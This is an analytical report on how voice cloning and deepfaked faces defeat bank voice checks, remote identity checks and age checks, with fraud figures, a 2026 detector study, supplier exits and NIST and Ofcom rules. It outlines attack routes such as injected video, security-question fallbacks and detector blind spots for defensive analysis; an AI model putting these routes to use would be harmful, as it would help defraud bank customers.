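| 2018 | £22.0m | 7,937 | £2,800 |
| 2019 | £23.6m | 11,199 | £2,100 |
| 2020 | £16.1m | 7,490 | £2,100 |
| 2021 | £15.5m | 4,623 | £3,400 |
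| 2022 | £14.7m | 3,076 | £4,800 |
| 2023 | £17.6m | 3,711 | £4,700 |
| 2024 | £16.7m | 3,733 | £4,500 |
| 2025 | £7.9m | 2,904 | £2,700 |

Losses to telephone banking fraud fell by 76% between their peak in 2015 and 2025. UK Finance attributes the fall partly to voice software, but also notes that fewer people use telephone banking. Much of the decline might have happened without voice checks, because internet banking fraud, which they do not prevent, fell by 61% over the same ten years. UK Finance's *2018 half year fraud update* (2018) also shows telephone banking losses falling from £17.6 million in late 2015 to £13.1 million in early 2016, then rising to £16.5 million. HSBC did not launch Voice ID until February 2016, so it can explain little of that first fall.

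In 2023, the year of the Lloyds test, losses and cases both rose for the first time since 2019, losses by £2.9 million and cases by 635. The main driver, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2024* (2024), was social engineering, in which criminals trick customers into revealing their security details and then impersonate them. Banks also stopped a smaller share of attempted telephone banking fraud, 63% by value compared with 78% in 2020. Cloned voices could have contributed to both changes, but so could more persuasive criminals with better stolen data.

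The later figures make a large wave of cloning unlikely. Telephone banking fraud fell to its lowest recorded level in 2025, in both losses and cases, when cloning software was presumably better and easier to find. Losses from all kinds of telephone banking fraud were £7.9 million that year, about 0.6% of the £1.28 billion that Britons lost to payment fraud. Even if every reported case had involved a cloned voice, the direct thefts would have been small for the industry as a whole, though the figures don't rule out some losses from cloning.

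Some harm would fall outside this ceiling. UK Finance counts only cases in which somebody lost money, so a call like Cox's would not appear. It also has a separate category for payments that criminals trick customers into making. Vahl describes a woman who believed a caller worked for her bank because he knew about her transactions. A criminal could get this information from a bank by using a cloned voice, and the loss would then appear under impersonation scams. Losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025, so there is no sign of a surge here either. But if scams that began with a cloned voice accounted for a few million pounds of these losses, it would be impossible to pick them out.

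HSBC's claims about prevented fraud look even more doubtful when compared with the industry figures. The bank said that Voice ID protected £395 million in 2019, but UK Finance reported that its members prevented a total of £268.9 million in remote banking fraud that year, across internet, telephone and mobile banking. In 2020, the industry's figure for telephone banking was £58 million, while HSBC claimed £208 million by mid-October. HSBC must have used a much broader definition of prevented fraud.

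### Is voice safer than security questions?

Security questions are weak too. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against British financial firms, describes how a stranger got through Santander's security process by answering questions about a customer and his account. The bank refunded the transactions that the customer did not recognise. Criminals can buy this kind of personal data in bulk, but they need a recording of each victim to clone voices.

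Suppose that thieves with stolen data pass security questions 60% of the time, as in the earlier break-even example, and that a clone passes the voice check 80% of the time. Thieves without a clone almost never match the voice. The voice check then stops more thieves than the questions do, as long as fewer than 75% of thieves use clones (0.60 ÷ 0.80). In early 2023, the share of thieves using clones against the average Lloyds customer was very likely below 75%. Cox thought most consumers were probably better off with the voice check, even though he had just beaten it.

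He made an exception for public figures with plenty of clear recordings online. A thief who targets a radio presenter with a large account is likely to use a cloned voice, so the share of that customer's attackers who use clones may be close to 100%. The banks' claim can therefore be true on average without holding for the people most at risk.

An impostor who fails the voice check may still be offered security questions. In a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a Santander customer said he believed he had passed the voice check on a call in August 2024, but an adviser told him he had failed and asked security questions, which he could not answer. This fallback is sensible because some genuine callers have a cold or a bad line, but it gives an attacker with both a cloned voice and stolen data two ways in. If the clone works 80% of the time and the stolen data 60%, and the two are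 independent, at least one works 92% of the time (1 − 0.2 × 0.4). A thief with only stolen data still has a 60% chance. With this fallback, the voice check improves security only if failing it leads to harder questions or makes the adviser more suspicious.

Security questions are also a low standard for judging voice checks. Rachel Tobac, who runs the security company SocialProof Security, told Cox that organisations using voice should switch to multi-factor authentication, which combines different kinds of proof. Lloyds and Santander did not say how their voice checks compared with this method.

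### How much do several layers help?

Banks are right that an attacker may have to beat more than one check. How much this helps depends on whether the same attackers can beat all of them:

share that passes both layers = share that passes the first × share of those that also passes the second

If two layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, 1% of attacks get through, because one in ten passes the first layer and one in ten of those passes the second. The figure rises to 5% if half of the attacks that pass the first layer also pass the second, and to 10% if all of them do, in which case the second layer adds nothing. A bank that tests each layer separately cannot tell which of these figures applies.

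The layers at Lloyds were a date of birth and a voice. As Cox notes, dates of birth are widely available from data breaches and social media. A criminal prepared enough to clone a voice would probably have the date too, so asking for it mainly stops people who make little effort.

Santander's combination was better. According to FStech's *Santander launches voice biometrics for telephone banking*, the caller's phone number and voice replaced the ID and security numbers that customers had previously keyed in. A criminal who clones a voice still doesn't have the victim's phone. But stealing the phone may help with the clone, because an unlocked phone often contains videos and voice messages from its owner, so one theft could defeat both layers.

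Santander said that its checks depended on the customer's request, so a payment might require more than a voice. Such a rule can protect the money, but it doesn't protect information that the system has already given out. At Lloyds, a date of birth and a cloned voice were enough to get the balance and recent transactions, which a criminal could use to prepare a scam even if later checks blocked a payment.

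Calling the customer back on a registered number is a more independent check, since a cloned voice does not help an impostor receive the call. But the bank cannot always reach the customer that way. In a 2026 decision on a complaint about Santander's voice recognition, the ombudsman Ray Lawley describes an adviser who could not reach a customer on her registered number because she had switched off her landline. He found that the bank had acted reasonably and that its offer of £50 was fair.

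Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* reports that Nuance recommended adding signals the caller does not see, such as the background environment and technical features of the call, and combining them in a risk score. The idea is reasonable, and Nuance could also sell it. The bank would still have to test whether calls with good voice clones also tend to pass these other checks.

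### A choice that customers could not judge

The voice checks were optional, as the banks said, so customers worried about clones could decline them. Finextra's *Santander introduces voice and phone ID authentication for UK phone banking* reports that customers could choose whether to take part, and another complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service involved a customer who made transactions by phone without having to register her voice.

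But customers needed to know there was a risk. When Cox tested Lloyds, the bank's website compared a voice to a fingerprint, as HSBC had in 2016. YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition* reports a similar comparison for Centrelink's voiceprint. The Australian Government Architecture's *Australian Taxation Office voice authentication solution* claims that the tax office's system minimises the risk of unauthorised access and identity theft. A customer who trusted these descriptions would not have guessed that four or five minutes of recorded speech might be enough to get into an account.

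A short warning would have made the choice much more meaningful. Radio presenters, whose voices are broadcast, could have decided that a security number suited them better. The bank would have lost a few enrolments and kept the time savings from everyone else.

### When it is reasonable to keep a breakable check

The time savings were large. FF News, in an article that quotes a Santander manager, reports that customers had failed security at the first try in 60% to 65% of 1.4 million calls because they forgot their PINs. Agents then spent an average of 72 seconds verifying each caller, and Nuance's software cut that to 30 seconds. This saved about 10,000 hours on those calls. At the £40 an hour assumed in the break-even model, that time is worth £400,000, equal to the losses from 80 thefts of £5,000.

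British banks also bore close to 100% of the loss when a thief transferred money directly. Customers have legal protection against losses from unauthorised fraud, and banks fully refunded them in more than 98% of cases, according to Finextra's *Criminals stole £1.2 billion from UK bank accounts in 2018*. If clones had cost Lloyds or Santander more than the checks saved, the banks would have had a strong reason to stop using the checks. They kept using them, which is some evidence that the losses were small, as the national figures also suggest.

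A customer can still lose a dispute. Under the rules quoted by the Financial Ombudsman Service, customers must take reasonable steps to keep their security details safe, and they bear the whole loss if they fail to do so, either deliberately or through gross negligence. Santander's terms listed the customer's voice as one of these details, but nobody can keep a voice secret, and giving a radio interview could not reasonably be called gross negligence. The more realistic danger, which Vladimiro Sassone raised after the HSBC test in 2017, is that a customer may be unable to prove that an imitator made the call.

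Scams that start with stolen account information leave customers with more of the loss. In the first half of 2018, banks returned 21% of the money that victims had been tricked into sending, and by 2025 the share had risen to 61%. Since October 2024, mandatory reimbursement rules have covered many domestic payments of up to £85,000, and in the first year victims got back 88% of the losses the rules covered. This has moved much of the cost back to the banks, but a refund does not make up for the distress or the loss of privacy.

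Keeping the voice check was therefore defensible for British banks, provided that a voice match alone could not release a payment and repeated failures blocked further attempts. Giving a caller the account's recent transactions after a date of birth and a voice match was much harder to defend. It saved the bank time on each call but made the customer an easier target for later scams. Requiring another check before disclosing transactions would have removed most of this risk, though the bank would have saved less time.

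Centrelink's case for keeping its check is harder to assess, because British fraud figures and refund rules do not apply in Australia. The harm from exposed benefit records would also fall mainly on the claimant, whatever the agency later repaid. Claimants who are dissatisfied with the check can decline the voiceprint, but they cannot switch to another agency as bank customers can switch banks.

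## 2025 and 2026: suppliers leave, a US standard bars voice checks, and some institutions keep them

After journalists used cloned voices to get past phone checks, Lloyds promised countermeasures against synthetic speech and Nuance pointed to its detector. In January 2026, Hong and colleagues at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Chinese online bank WeBank published measurements of both the voice comparison and the detector meant to protect it. By then, Amazon and Google were leaving the market for voice checks, and NIST had prohibited voice comparison in its standard for federal agencies.

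### Cloned voices against a strict verifier

The team chose 25 men and 25 women from a public collection of Mandarin speech and trained three freely available cloning programs on 20 minutes of each person's voice. Each program produced 20 minutes of synthetic speech per person. At a threshold that would admit only one ordinary impostor in 10,000, the verifier accepted 83% of the clones from one text-to-speech program, 56% from another, and 43% from a third program that converts one person's speech into another person's voice.

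A stricter threshold would not solve the problem, because it would also reject many genuine callers. Clones from the three programs scored 0.68, 0.60 and 0.56 on average, while two genuine recordings of one speaker typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. If the clones' scores were spread evenly around their averages, the threshold was between 0.56 and 0.60, since more than half of the second program's clones passed and fewer than half of the third's did. To stop most clones from the best program, an operator would have to raise the threshold above 0.68, which is well inside the range for genuine callers.

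These rates do not apply directly to any bank. The paper's abstract refers to commercial systems, but the team tested only one research design, which it had trained on public recordings. The cloning programs also had four or five times as much speech to learn from as those the journalists used in 2023, and the team did not send the clones over a telephone line. A poor line removes detail from a voice, which could help or hurt an impostor. But the study measured how often clones pass, which the journalists' tests did not.

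### Why detectors miss new fakes

Hong and colleagues also tested a strong detector of synthetic speech, built on a model already trained on 436,000 hours of speech in many languages. They then trained the detector on real and cloned speech from 30 of their 50 speakers and tested it on ten others. Its equal error rate was 0.83%, compared with 12.43% for an older design.

The speakers in that test were new to the detector, but the cloning programs were not. The team then collected 326 clips, 157 real and 169 made by eight speech systems that were new to the detector. The equal error rate rose to 24.84%. At the equal-error threshold, the detector missed about 42 of the fakes and rejected about 39 of the real recordings.

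Such detectors fail because training rewards them for finding any difference between the real and fake examples, and the easiest differences are often traces of a particular cloning method. Many cloning programs use a vocoder, which turns a description of the sound into an audible wave and can leave small breaks and distortions in the signal. A detector that relies on these traces does very well until somebody builds a program that doesn't leave them. Many of the failures the team examined involved newer systems that produce natural rhythm and breathing without the familiar flaws.

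Two further tests suggest that the method of synthesis matters more than other changes. On two collections of English fakes from 2021, the detector trained on Mandarin had error rates of only 3.5% and 4.6%. Background noise initially raised the error rate to 16.24%, but training on noisy recordings brought it down to 2.55%. Engineers can prepare for noise because they know roughly what it will sound like, but they can't collect examples from a cloning program that doesn't exist yet. According to the paper, new designs appear every month, while retraining takes months or years.

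The exact figure of 24.84% is less certain than the direction of the change. With 169 fakes, chance could move the result by six or seven percentage points either way, but even an error rate of 18% would be more than 20 times the rate on familiar fakes. The fakes also came from eight systems, a small sample of what attackers might use. Many of the clips came from systems available only as demonstrations, whose makers presumably published their best examples.

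The equal error rate also makes the detector look better than it is. Researchers can pick a new threshold for each test, but a bank has to set one in advance. The detector missed only a quarter of the new fakes at a threshold that also rejected a quarter of the real recordings. No call centre could tolerate that many false alarms, and a threshold that produced fewer would let more fakes through.

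### Detection as a patch

False alarms are a problem even when the fakes are familiar. Suppose a bank receives a million calls, 100 of which come from clones. At an error rate of 0.83%, the detector catches 99 of them but also flags about 8,300 genuine callers, so only one flag in 85 is correct. At ten minutes per flag, a fraud team would need about 1,400 hours to review them all. The bank will be tempted to raise the threshold for flagging a call, which would let more clones through.

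Nuance let its customers make this choice. Its *2.27.0* (2024), the release notes for its call-centre product Gatekeeper, lists three new settings for the risk score. One balanced false alarms against missed fakes, one caught as many fakes as possible, and one kept false alarms low at the risk of missing some attacks. Two banks could therefore both truthfully say they used synthetic speech detection, yet have very different chances of stopping the same cloned voice.

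A bank may also have a detector that it isn't running. Amazon's competing product, Voice ID, could check for recordings and synthetic speech, but only if the customer had switched on fraud detection, according to Amazon's AWS guide *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*. A call centre that enabled only authentication received no spoofing score. In November 2025 Nuance fixed a fault in Gatekeeper that had left synthetic voice detection missing, according to Nuance's *2.37.0* (2025). The same release withdrew two older risk factors, one for played-back recordings and one for liveness. Nuance gave no reason, and newer models may have replaced them, but customers that had relied on them had to change their software.

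Detection is still worth having. If 83% of clones match the voiceprint and the detector misses a quarter of those, about 21% get through, and an attacker using an old cloning program will succeed much less often. But detectors become less effective as cloning programs change, so a bank that never tests its detector against new fakes will not know how much protection it has left. Hong and colleagues concluded that voice alone is unlikely to provide reliable protection and recommended combining it with other factors.

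### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Amazon had offered Voice ID since 2021. The service built a voiceprint from 30 seconds of ordinary speech, needed ten seconds of speech by default to verify a later call, and could compare callers with a list of known fraudsters. In AWS's *Amazon Connect Monthly Newsletter* (2025), Amazon told customers that sign-ups had closed on 20 May 2025 and that support would end on 20 May 2026. It gave no reason, saying only that it had decided "after careful consideration".

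*AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that two months after Amazon's announcement, Google removed all references to its Speaker ID from its website and redirected visitors from the product's page.

Microsoft mattered more than either, because Nuance held 80% to 90% of the market when Microsoft acquired it in 2022. Matt Smallman, a consultant on call-centre security, told Mitchell that the original Nuance team had since left and that relationships with major clients had faded. Gatekeeper had officially been off sale since July 2024, though companies were still buying and using it. Smallman was 95% sure that it would be gone or look very different within five years.

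Sources disagree about when support for Gatekeeper ends. *The Gen AI First Alternative to Nuance Gatekeeper*, a sales page from its competitor Resemble AI, gives December 2025 for the hosted service and June 2026 for installations on customers' own servers. These dates probably come from a notice Nuance sent to partners and customers in August 2024. *Nuance to Stop Supporting On-Premise Contact Centers* (Mitchell, 2024) reported the same dates, mainly for Nuance's speech recognition and text-to-speech software.

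Microsoft then revised the end dates on 17 October 2024, according to a notice to customers from Genesys (2024), a call-centre company that resold Nuance's software. The new date for SecuritySuite, Nuance's voice biometrics for customers' own servers, was 30 June 2028. Genesys' *Deprecation* (2024) gives 31 May 2027 as the end date for Nuance's hosted speech products. Neither notice covers the hosted Gatekeeper service, but Microsoft clearly did not close it in December 2025. Nuance's *2.42.0* (2026) renewed a security certificate for the service until April 2027, and *2.43.0* (2026), dated 3 June, updated the software that connects it to customers' telephone systems.

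| Product | Closed to new customers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Voice ID | 20 May 2025 | Until 20 May 2026 |
| Nuance SecuritySuite, on customers' own servers | August 2024 | Until 30 June 2028 |
| Nuance Gatekeeper, hosted | July 2024, by Smallman's account | Updates still appearing in June 2026 |

The June release changed nothing in Gatekeeper's core, its web portal or the screen that agents use. That fits Smallman's view that Microsoft was letting the product fade without ever deciding to abandon it. A bank can easily tolerate this for years, because the check keeps working and nobody has to approve a replacement.

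### Fear of clones or weak sales

Smallman thought Amazon and Google left mainly because they had sold cheap, "good enough" products that never suited the large banks, lacking customisation, fraud watchlists and synthetic speech detection. He was at least partly wrong about Amazon, since AWS's guide describes both a watchlist and a spoofing detector, though they may not have been good enough for a big bank. His secondary reason was that as synthetic speech became harder to detect, a compromise would do more damage to a supplier's reputation, which made it easier for both companies to step away. This gives some support to reading the departures as an admission that cloning had defeated voice checks.

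Simon Marchand, a fraud and biometrics consultant, told Biometric Update that Amazon "didn't know what it was doing with voice biometrics" and had invested too little in it (*Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*).

The companies' actions at the time are better evidence of why they left than consultants' comments about them. Amazon recommended that its customers move to Pindrop, a specialist whose products also authenticate callers by voice. A company that thought voice comparison was hopeless is unlikely to have done this, although the move also passed the risk of embarrassment to a specialist with its own liveness detection. Amazon closed Pinpoint, an unrelated marketing service, to new customers on the same day as Voice ID. The Nuance products that Microsoft stopped selling in 2024 included speech recognition and text-to-speech, which voice clones do not threaten,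 and Nuance directed customers to Microsoft's own call-centre and AI services.

Microsoft then returned to the market in August 2026, when it announced voice authentication as a built-in feature of its call-centre software. In *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), a notice to customers dated 12 August, it promised general release on 15 September. In a notice of the same title issued the next day, it promised a public preview on 31 August. The feature can verify callers who speak to a human or to an AI agent. Microsoft listed shorter calls and lower staffing costs among the benefits, much as Nuance had in 2014. Neither notice mentioned cloned voices. One-time passwords and security questions are available as optional additional checks.

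Suppliers left mostly for commercial reasons. Voice checks were a small business for very large companies, and Smallman thought they needed more hands-on work with each customer than Microsoft likes to provide. Voice cloning probably made the decision to leave easier, because it made good checks more expensive to provide. There was still money in voice checks for specialists such as Pindrop, whose revenue had passed $100 million by mid-2025.

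### What a supplier's exit does to its customers

A bank that loses its supplier generally loses its voiceprints too. Amazon told customers that they could not transfer enrolments to Pindrop and would have to enrol callers again, but Biometric Update reported that customers could migrate their data through another Amazon feature. Amazon's statement is more reliable on the voiceprints themselves, because a voiceprint is a list of numbers produced by one company's neural network, and another company's network cannot use it. The discrepancy could be explained by the recordings of callers' speech that Amazon also stored, from which a new supplier might be able to build new voiceprints.

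Enrolling everyone again is expensive and creates a security risk. Amazon's guide instructs agents to confirm a new caller's identity by existing means before enrolling them, such as a code sent by text message or their mother's maiden name. For many callers, this check is the security question that the voiceprint was supposed to replace. If an impostor passes the check, the system will store the impostor's voice as the customer's and reject the real customer afterwards.

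On the other hand, the supplier's exit removes one of the main reasons for keeping a weak check, which is that replacing it costs money. Suppose a bank would spend £3 million to move its customers to another voice system, or £4 million to move them to a check on the caller's phone. If a successful theft costs the bank £2,500, as in the break-even model at a loss share of 50%, the phone check must prevent 1,600 thefts to pay for itself while the old system still works. Once the supplier has gone, the bank has to spend at least £3 million anyway, so the phone check costs only £1 million more and must prevent only 400 thefts to cover the difference. These figures are illustrative and assume equal running costs, but they suggest that banks are more likely to abandon voice when a contract ends than when a journalist fools the system.

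### Warnings from OpenAI

In spring 2024, before any of these suppliers left, OpenAI urged businesses to take steps such as "phasing out voice-based authentication". It was preparing its own voice-cloning tool at the time, which Mitchell notes it had still not released 16 months later. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference in Washington that AI had fully defeated voiceprint checks, and that it terrified him that some financial institutions still accepted them for moving large sums.

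Altman had co-founded Tools for Humanity, a company that identifies people by scanning their irises and stood to gain if banks looked for a replacement for voice checks. In its warning, OpenAI also asked banks to adapt to a danger that its own tool would increase. But OpenAI presumably lost sales by holding the tool back, which makes the warning more credible than most advice from a supplier.

Altman's phrase "fully defeated" is too strong, because between 17% and 57% of the clones in the 2026 study failed, even against a verifier with no detector behind it. But he was talking about large transfers, and a check that admits most good clones is inadequate for those.

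Smallman considered cloning more dangerous to customers in scam calls, where the criminal poses as bank staff. Dropping voice checks would not prevent these scams, and could make them slightly worse if the bank went back to verifying customers by details they can give away over the phone.

### Whom the American prohibition binds

The NIST standard published in July 2025 (Temoshok and colleagues) prohibits voice checks: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." NIST uses the capital letters to mark a requirement. The same part of the standard, on defences against fakes, permits face recognition if it has such a defence, but makes no similar exception for voice. An agency may not use voice comparison even alongside a physical authenticator, so a combination like Santander's, which checked the caller's voice and registered phone number, would not comply.

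The standard applies to US federal agencies, except for national security systems. Other organisations may follow it voluntarily, so it does not stop American or British banks, or the Australian tax office, from using voice checks. NIST wrote it for people who log in to government systems over a network, and it is less clear how far it applies to a caller speaking to a call-centre agent.

The US standard's indirect effect may be larger. Banks often defended voice checks by comparing them with security questions, and customers had no authoritative source to cite in reply. A customer who loses a dispute over a cloned voice can now point out that the US government's technical standard bars the method. That makes it harder for a bank to argue that only the real customer could have made the call, though it does not settle who should pay.

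### Restricted authenticators as a way to retire weak checks

NIST is more lenient with another weak method, codes sent over the telephone network by text message or phone call. It allows them as a "restricted authenticator", a category for methods that are less secure than the alternatives but that some public services still need. These codes are the only method in the category. NIST says that a method's resistance to attack usually declines as threats evolve, so an organisation that accepts a restricted authenticator must assess the risk and acknowledge that it will probably grow. If the organisation finds the risk to any party unacceptable, it must use another method.

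The provider of the login service must also offer users at least one unrestricted method that is strong enough for the service, and give them meaningful notice of the security risks and of the alternative. Its risk assessment must cover the additional risks to users as well as to the organisations that rely on the login. It must also write a migration plan for when the restricted method is no longer acceptable.

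NIST justifies these duties on the grounds that several parties bear the losses from a wrong decision, and that users may not understand the risk or be able to control it. This is close to Anderson's argument about cash machines. The rules make the organisation consider losses that its own accounts would omit, and they let users avoid the risk, but they do not change how losses are shared.

If applied to voice checks, the rules would have changed what British banks did in 2023 and 2024, though the banks might still have kept the checks. Lloyds and Santander already let customers decline, but a website that compares a voice to a fingerprint does not give customers meaningful notice. The banks would also have had to offer an alternative better than a security question, since customers gain little by swapping one weak check for another.

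The migration plan might have been the most useful of the four. When Nuance announced in 2024 that it would withdraw its products, customers complained that they had few upgrade options and little guidance. David Macias, a consultant, told Mitchell that some of his clients needed more than a year to upgrade and that a deadline of June 2026 was too tight. Microsoft extended the deadline to 2028 within three weeks of that report. A bank with a migration plan would have needed the extra time less.

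The rules also have a weakness, which is that an organisation can satisfy most of them on paper, with a notice that nobody reads and a migration plan that has no date. NIST sets no deadline for retiring phone codes, so agencies can keep using this restricted method for as long as they are willing to accept the risk. Amazon recommended codes by text message as one of two replacements for Voice ID. A federal agency that switched to text codes would have moved from a prohibited method to a restricted one, which is an improvement but not a good long-term choice.

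### Institutions that still use voice

Some institutions have kept old systems that they can no longer easily maintain. In February 2026, Park (2026), writing on Microsoft's support forum in the name of the Industrial Bank of Korea, reported that a security patch to a database server had cut off the bank's Nuance FreeSpeech 12 voice engine and caused a complete outage. Park asked for help restoring the voice check and for an official document stating when support for the product would end, which the bank needed to plan its modernisation.

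Other institutions are adopting voice checks for the first time. In 2025, Metro Credit Union, the largest state-chartered credit union in Massachusetts, with nearly 200,000 members, arranged to install a voice system from the specialist Illuma Labs. According to Biometric Update, Illuma said members could get into their accounts with just their voice and would wait less. Small institutions like this one have fewer fraud specialists than a large bank and depend more on the supplier's assurances. They may also be less attractive to criminals, as long as easier targets remain.

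The Australian tax office, Centrelink and Santander all bought their voice checks from Nuance. Any of them that runs the software on its own servers and keeps paying for maintenance or a subscription can receive support until 30 June 2028. Subscribers can still add licences until 30 June 2027. Owners of perpetual licences can no longer add more, but they may keep using the software after support ends, without fixes or updates. The lack of updates would be a serious loss for a detector of synthetic speech, which depends on training against new fakes to stay useful.

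The move to AI agents on the telephone is likely to create new demand. A human agent who hears an oddly flat voice or a long pause before each answer may become suspicious. If an AI agent both verifies the caller and carries out the request, that chance to notice a fake voice is lost, unless the bank gives the AI agent a detector at least as good as a human listener. Microsoft designed its new feature for calls with AI agents as well as with people.

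Institutions can also keep part of a voice system and drop the rest. In November 2025 Nuance added a new version of a Gatekeeper mode that compares callers only with known fraudsters' voices, like those in HSBC's library, which suggests that some customers want this comparison on its own. This mode will not recognise a fraudster who uses a clone of the victim's voice, but without a voice login, the clone alone is no longer enough to get into the account.

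Smallman would prefer to check the device. Telephone companies already authenticate the phones on their networks, and he thinks their failure to share this information with banks is the real missed opportunity. But a bank cannot introduce such a check without the telephone companies, which do not bear the losses it would prevent.

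## 2023 to 2026: fake faces, remote identity checks and age checks

Telephone voice checks protect existing accounts. A bank has no voiceprint or earlier photograph of someone opening a new account from home, so it often relies on an identity document and a selfie. From about 2023, AI image software made both much easier to fake. Soon afterwards, Britain and Australia began requiring online platforms to check their users' ages, and many platforms chose software that estimates age from a face.

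### Opening an account with a document and a selfie

In a typical remote check, software looks for signs of forgery in the document, tests whether the selfie or video shows a live person, and compares the face with the photo on the document. The bank also looks up the name and address in other records.

Criminals can alter the photograph on a genuine document or generate an entirely fake one. They can also hold a mask or a screen up to the camera (a presentation attack) or insert a fabricated video into the data stream (an injection attack).

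Fraud with an invented identity leaves fewer people to complain than fraud with a stolen one, because a person whose identity was stolen may eventually get a letter about a loan they never took out.

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN (2024), collects banks' reports of suspicious activity. Starting in 2023, it received more reports of suspected deepfakes, often forged identity documents. Criminals had opened accounts with documents that appeared to be AI-generated and used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds, including cheque fraud, loan fraud and scams in which the victim authorises the payment.

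FinCEN gave no total for the losses, and a total would be hard to calculate. The victim usually banks elsewhere, and the bank that opened the criminal's account may lose little or nothing, so it may have little financial reason to improve the check. Britain's reimbursement rules of October 2024 changed this for many scams by making the bank that received the money pay half of the refund.

According to FinCEN, banks often found the fakes only when they reviewed a customer's documents a second time. Nobody knows how many fakes passed both reviews. The tax-invoice fraud that Chinese prosecutors announced in 2021 is still one of the few cases in which officials said how much money was involved in a fraud that got past a face check.

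Industry figures are less useful. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes a 2025 survey of 125 banking and payments executives. A third said their institutions had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes, 47% were preparing for such attacks, and 20% had no formal plan. The survey did not separate fake faces at account opening from cloned voices on the telephone. The article also quotes a forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte that US fraud losses involving generative AI would rise from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The forecast covers every kind of AI-assisted fraud, so it is very weak evidence about face checks.

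### Defences against injected video

Banks have mostly kept their face checks and added other safeguards. Stearns Bank, for example, told American Banker that it combined biometrics with other factors and warning signs such as a change of device. The bank advised against abandoning biometrics altogether.

One patch is injection detection, which looks for evidence that the video did not come from a real camera. FinCEN mentions software that detects webcam plug-ins, which can play an old recording as if it were live. It also advises banks to be suspicious of applicants who, during a live check, report repeated glitches or ask to switch to another means of communication. Honest customers have glitches too, so glitches are a reason to look more closely rather than to refuse the account.

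Device attestation uses the phone's hardware to provide cryptographic evidence that the phone and the bank's app are unmodified, which makes it harder to replace the camera's output. It works best in an app on a recent phone. Attackers have an easier route if the bank also lets customers apply through a web browser on a laptop, but requiring a recent phone excludes some honest applicants.

Many passports and identity cards contain a chip with a digitally signed copy of the holder's photograph. If the customer's phone reads the chip, the bank can verify the signature, which a forger cannot fake with image software. Chip reading is therefore very effective against invented documents, but it does not stop a thief who has a stolen passport and injects a video of its real owner.

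FinCEN also recommends multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone. This protects existing accounts well, but it helps less when a criminal opens a new one, because they can register their own phone and the code then confirms only that the same person is logging in again.

A bank can also limit what a customer can do after passing only a face check. It might hold large incoming payments to a new account for a few days, or ask for more evidence before releasing them. Two of FinCEN's warning signs are rapid transactions in a new account and withdrawals immediately after a deposit, so a delay would hurt launderers far more than most ordinary customers. The delay would also reduce the harm from fakes that detectors miss.

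### What certification covers

In July 2025 the NIST standard by Temoshok and colleagues made some of these defences compulsory for US government services. According to the supplier iProov (2025), the second of the standard's three assurance levels requires remote checks without a live session to include both a defence against presentation attacks and a search for signs of AI generation.

The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, turned the standard into criteria that an assessor can check. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that Kantara published the criteria for identity proofing in March 2026 and later added the criteria for logging in. The new requirements include injection detection, but certificates issued under the previous version of the standard remain valid, and their holders can wait to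 switch until their next assessment, which happens every three years. A service that passed just before the change could show customers its certificate until about 2029 without any assessor having examined its defences against injection.

Buyers also need to know which attacks and platforms a certificate covers. iProov holds separate certificates for injection attacks, under the European specification CEN/TS 18099, and for presentation attacks, from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group (iProov, 2025). Biometric Update reports that Identomat earned a high-level injection certificate for its iOS software, but a bank cannot use that certificate to judge how well the company's check works on an Android phone or in a browser.

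The laboratory tests one product with a specific set of attacks. It cannot test tools that criminals have not yet built, or settings the buyer chooses later, such as a limit on attempts. Certification is still worth having, because most buyers cannot run such tests themselves and would otherwise have to rely on the supplier's word. It would be more useful if assessors also examined the system as the bank runs it, including what happens to people who fail.

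### China's right to an alternative

China's *Measures for the Security Management of the Application of Facial Recognition Technology*, in force since 1 June 2025, address reliance on face checks rather than their accuracy. An organisation may not make face recognition the only way to verify people if another method serves the same purpose. It must offer a reasonable and convenient alternative to anyone who refuses a face check, unless other national rules provide otherwise. Organisations that hold the face data of at least 100,000 people must register with the authorities.

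The rule mainly protects privacy and choice, but it also makes a broken check easier to withdraw. An organisation that already runs an alternative for customers who refuse the check can switch everyone to it. Hive Box had a fallback when it dropped its face check, but the US tax agency lacked an adequate one.

Attackers can also choose the alternative to a face check, just as they can when a voice check falls back on security questions. The alternative therefore has to be about as strong as the face check, and making it that strong costs money.

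### Britain's age checks and the video game character

Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography and certain other harmful content to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children away from it. That day, users reported that the face check on the chat platform Discord had accepted a character from the video game *Death Stranding*. According to PinkNews' *Users claim Discord’s age verification test can be tricked* (2025), the character also passed a second test, which required users to open and close their mouths to show that they were real. The Express Tribune's *Players in UK are bypassing age verification using Death Stranding 2* named Reddit as well as Discord, and identified their age-check suppliers as Persona and k-ID.

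The character has the face of Norman Reedus, a middle-aged actor, so the age estimate was correct. The liveness detection failed because it required a movement that the character could make.

Ofcom, the regulator, accepts seven methods as capable of being highly effective, including estimating age from a face, matching the user to a photo ID, and checking a credit card or bank record. It does not accept a user's own statement of their age. A service must also use the method properly, with liveness detection where relevant. Face estimates also need a challenge age, which works like the shop rule that anyone who looks under 25 must show identification, even though the legal limit is 18.

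Not every service did this. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) examined 32 services. They completed more than 69 million checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Five of the social media services checked a user's age before showing adult content. All five offered face estimates, and four used no challenge age. Some services in the wider sample lacked liveness detection. Ofcom did not name them, so the public cannot tell whether Discord or Reddit was among them or has since repaired its check.

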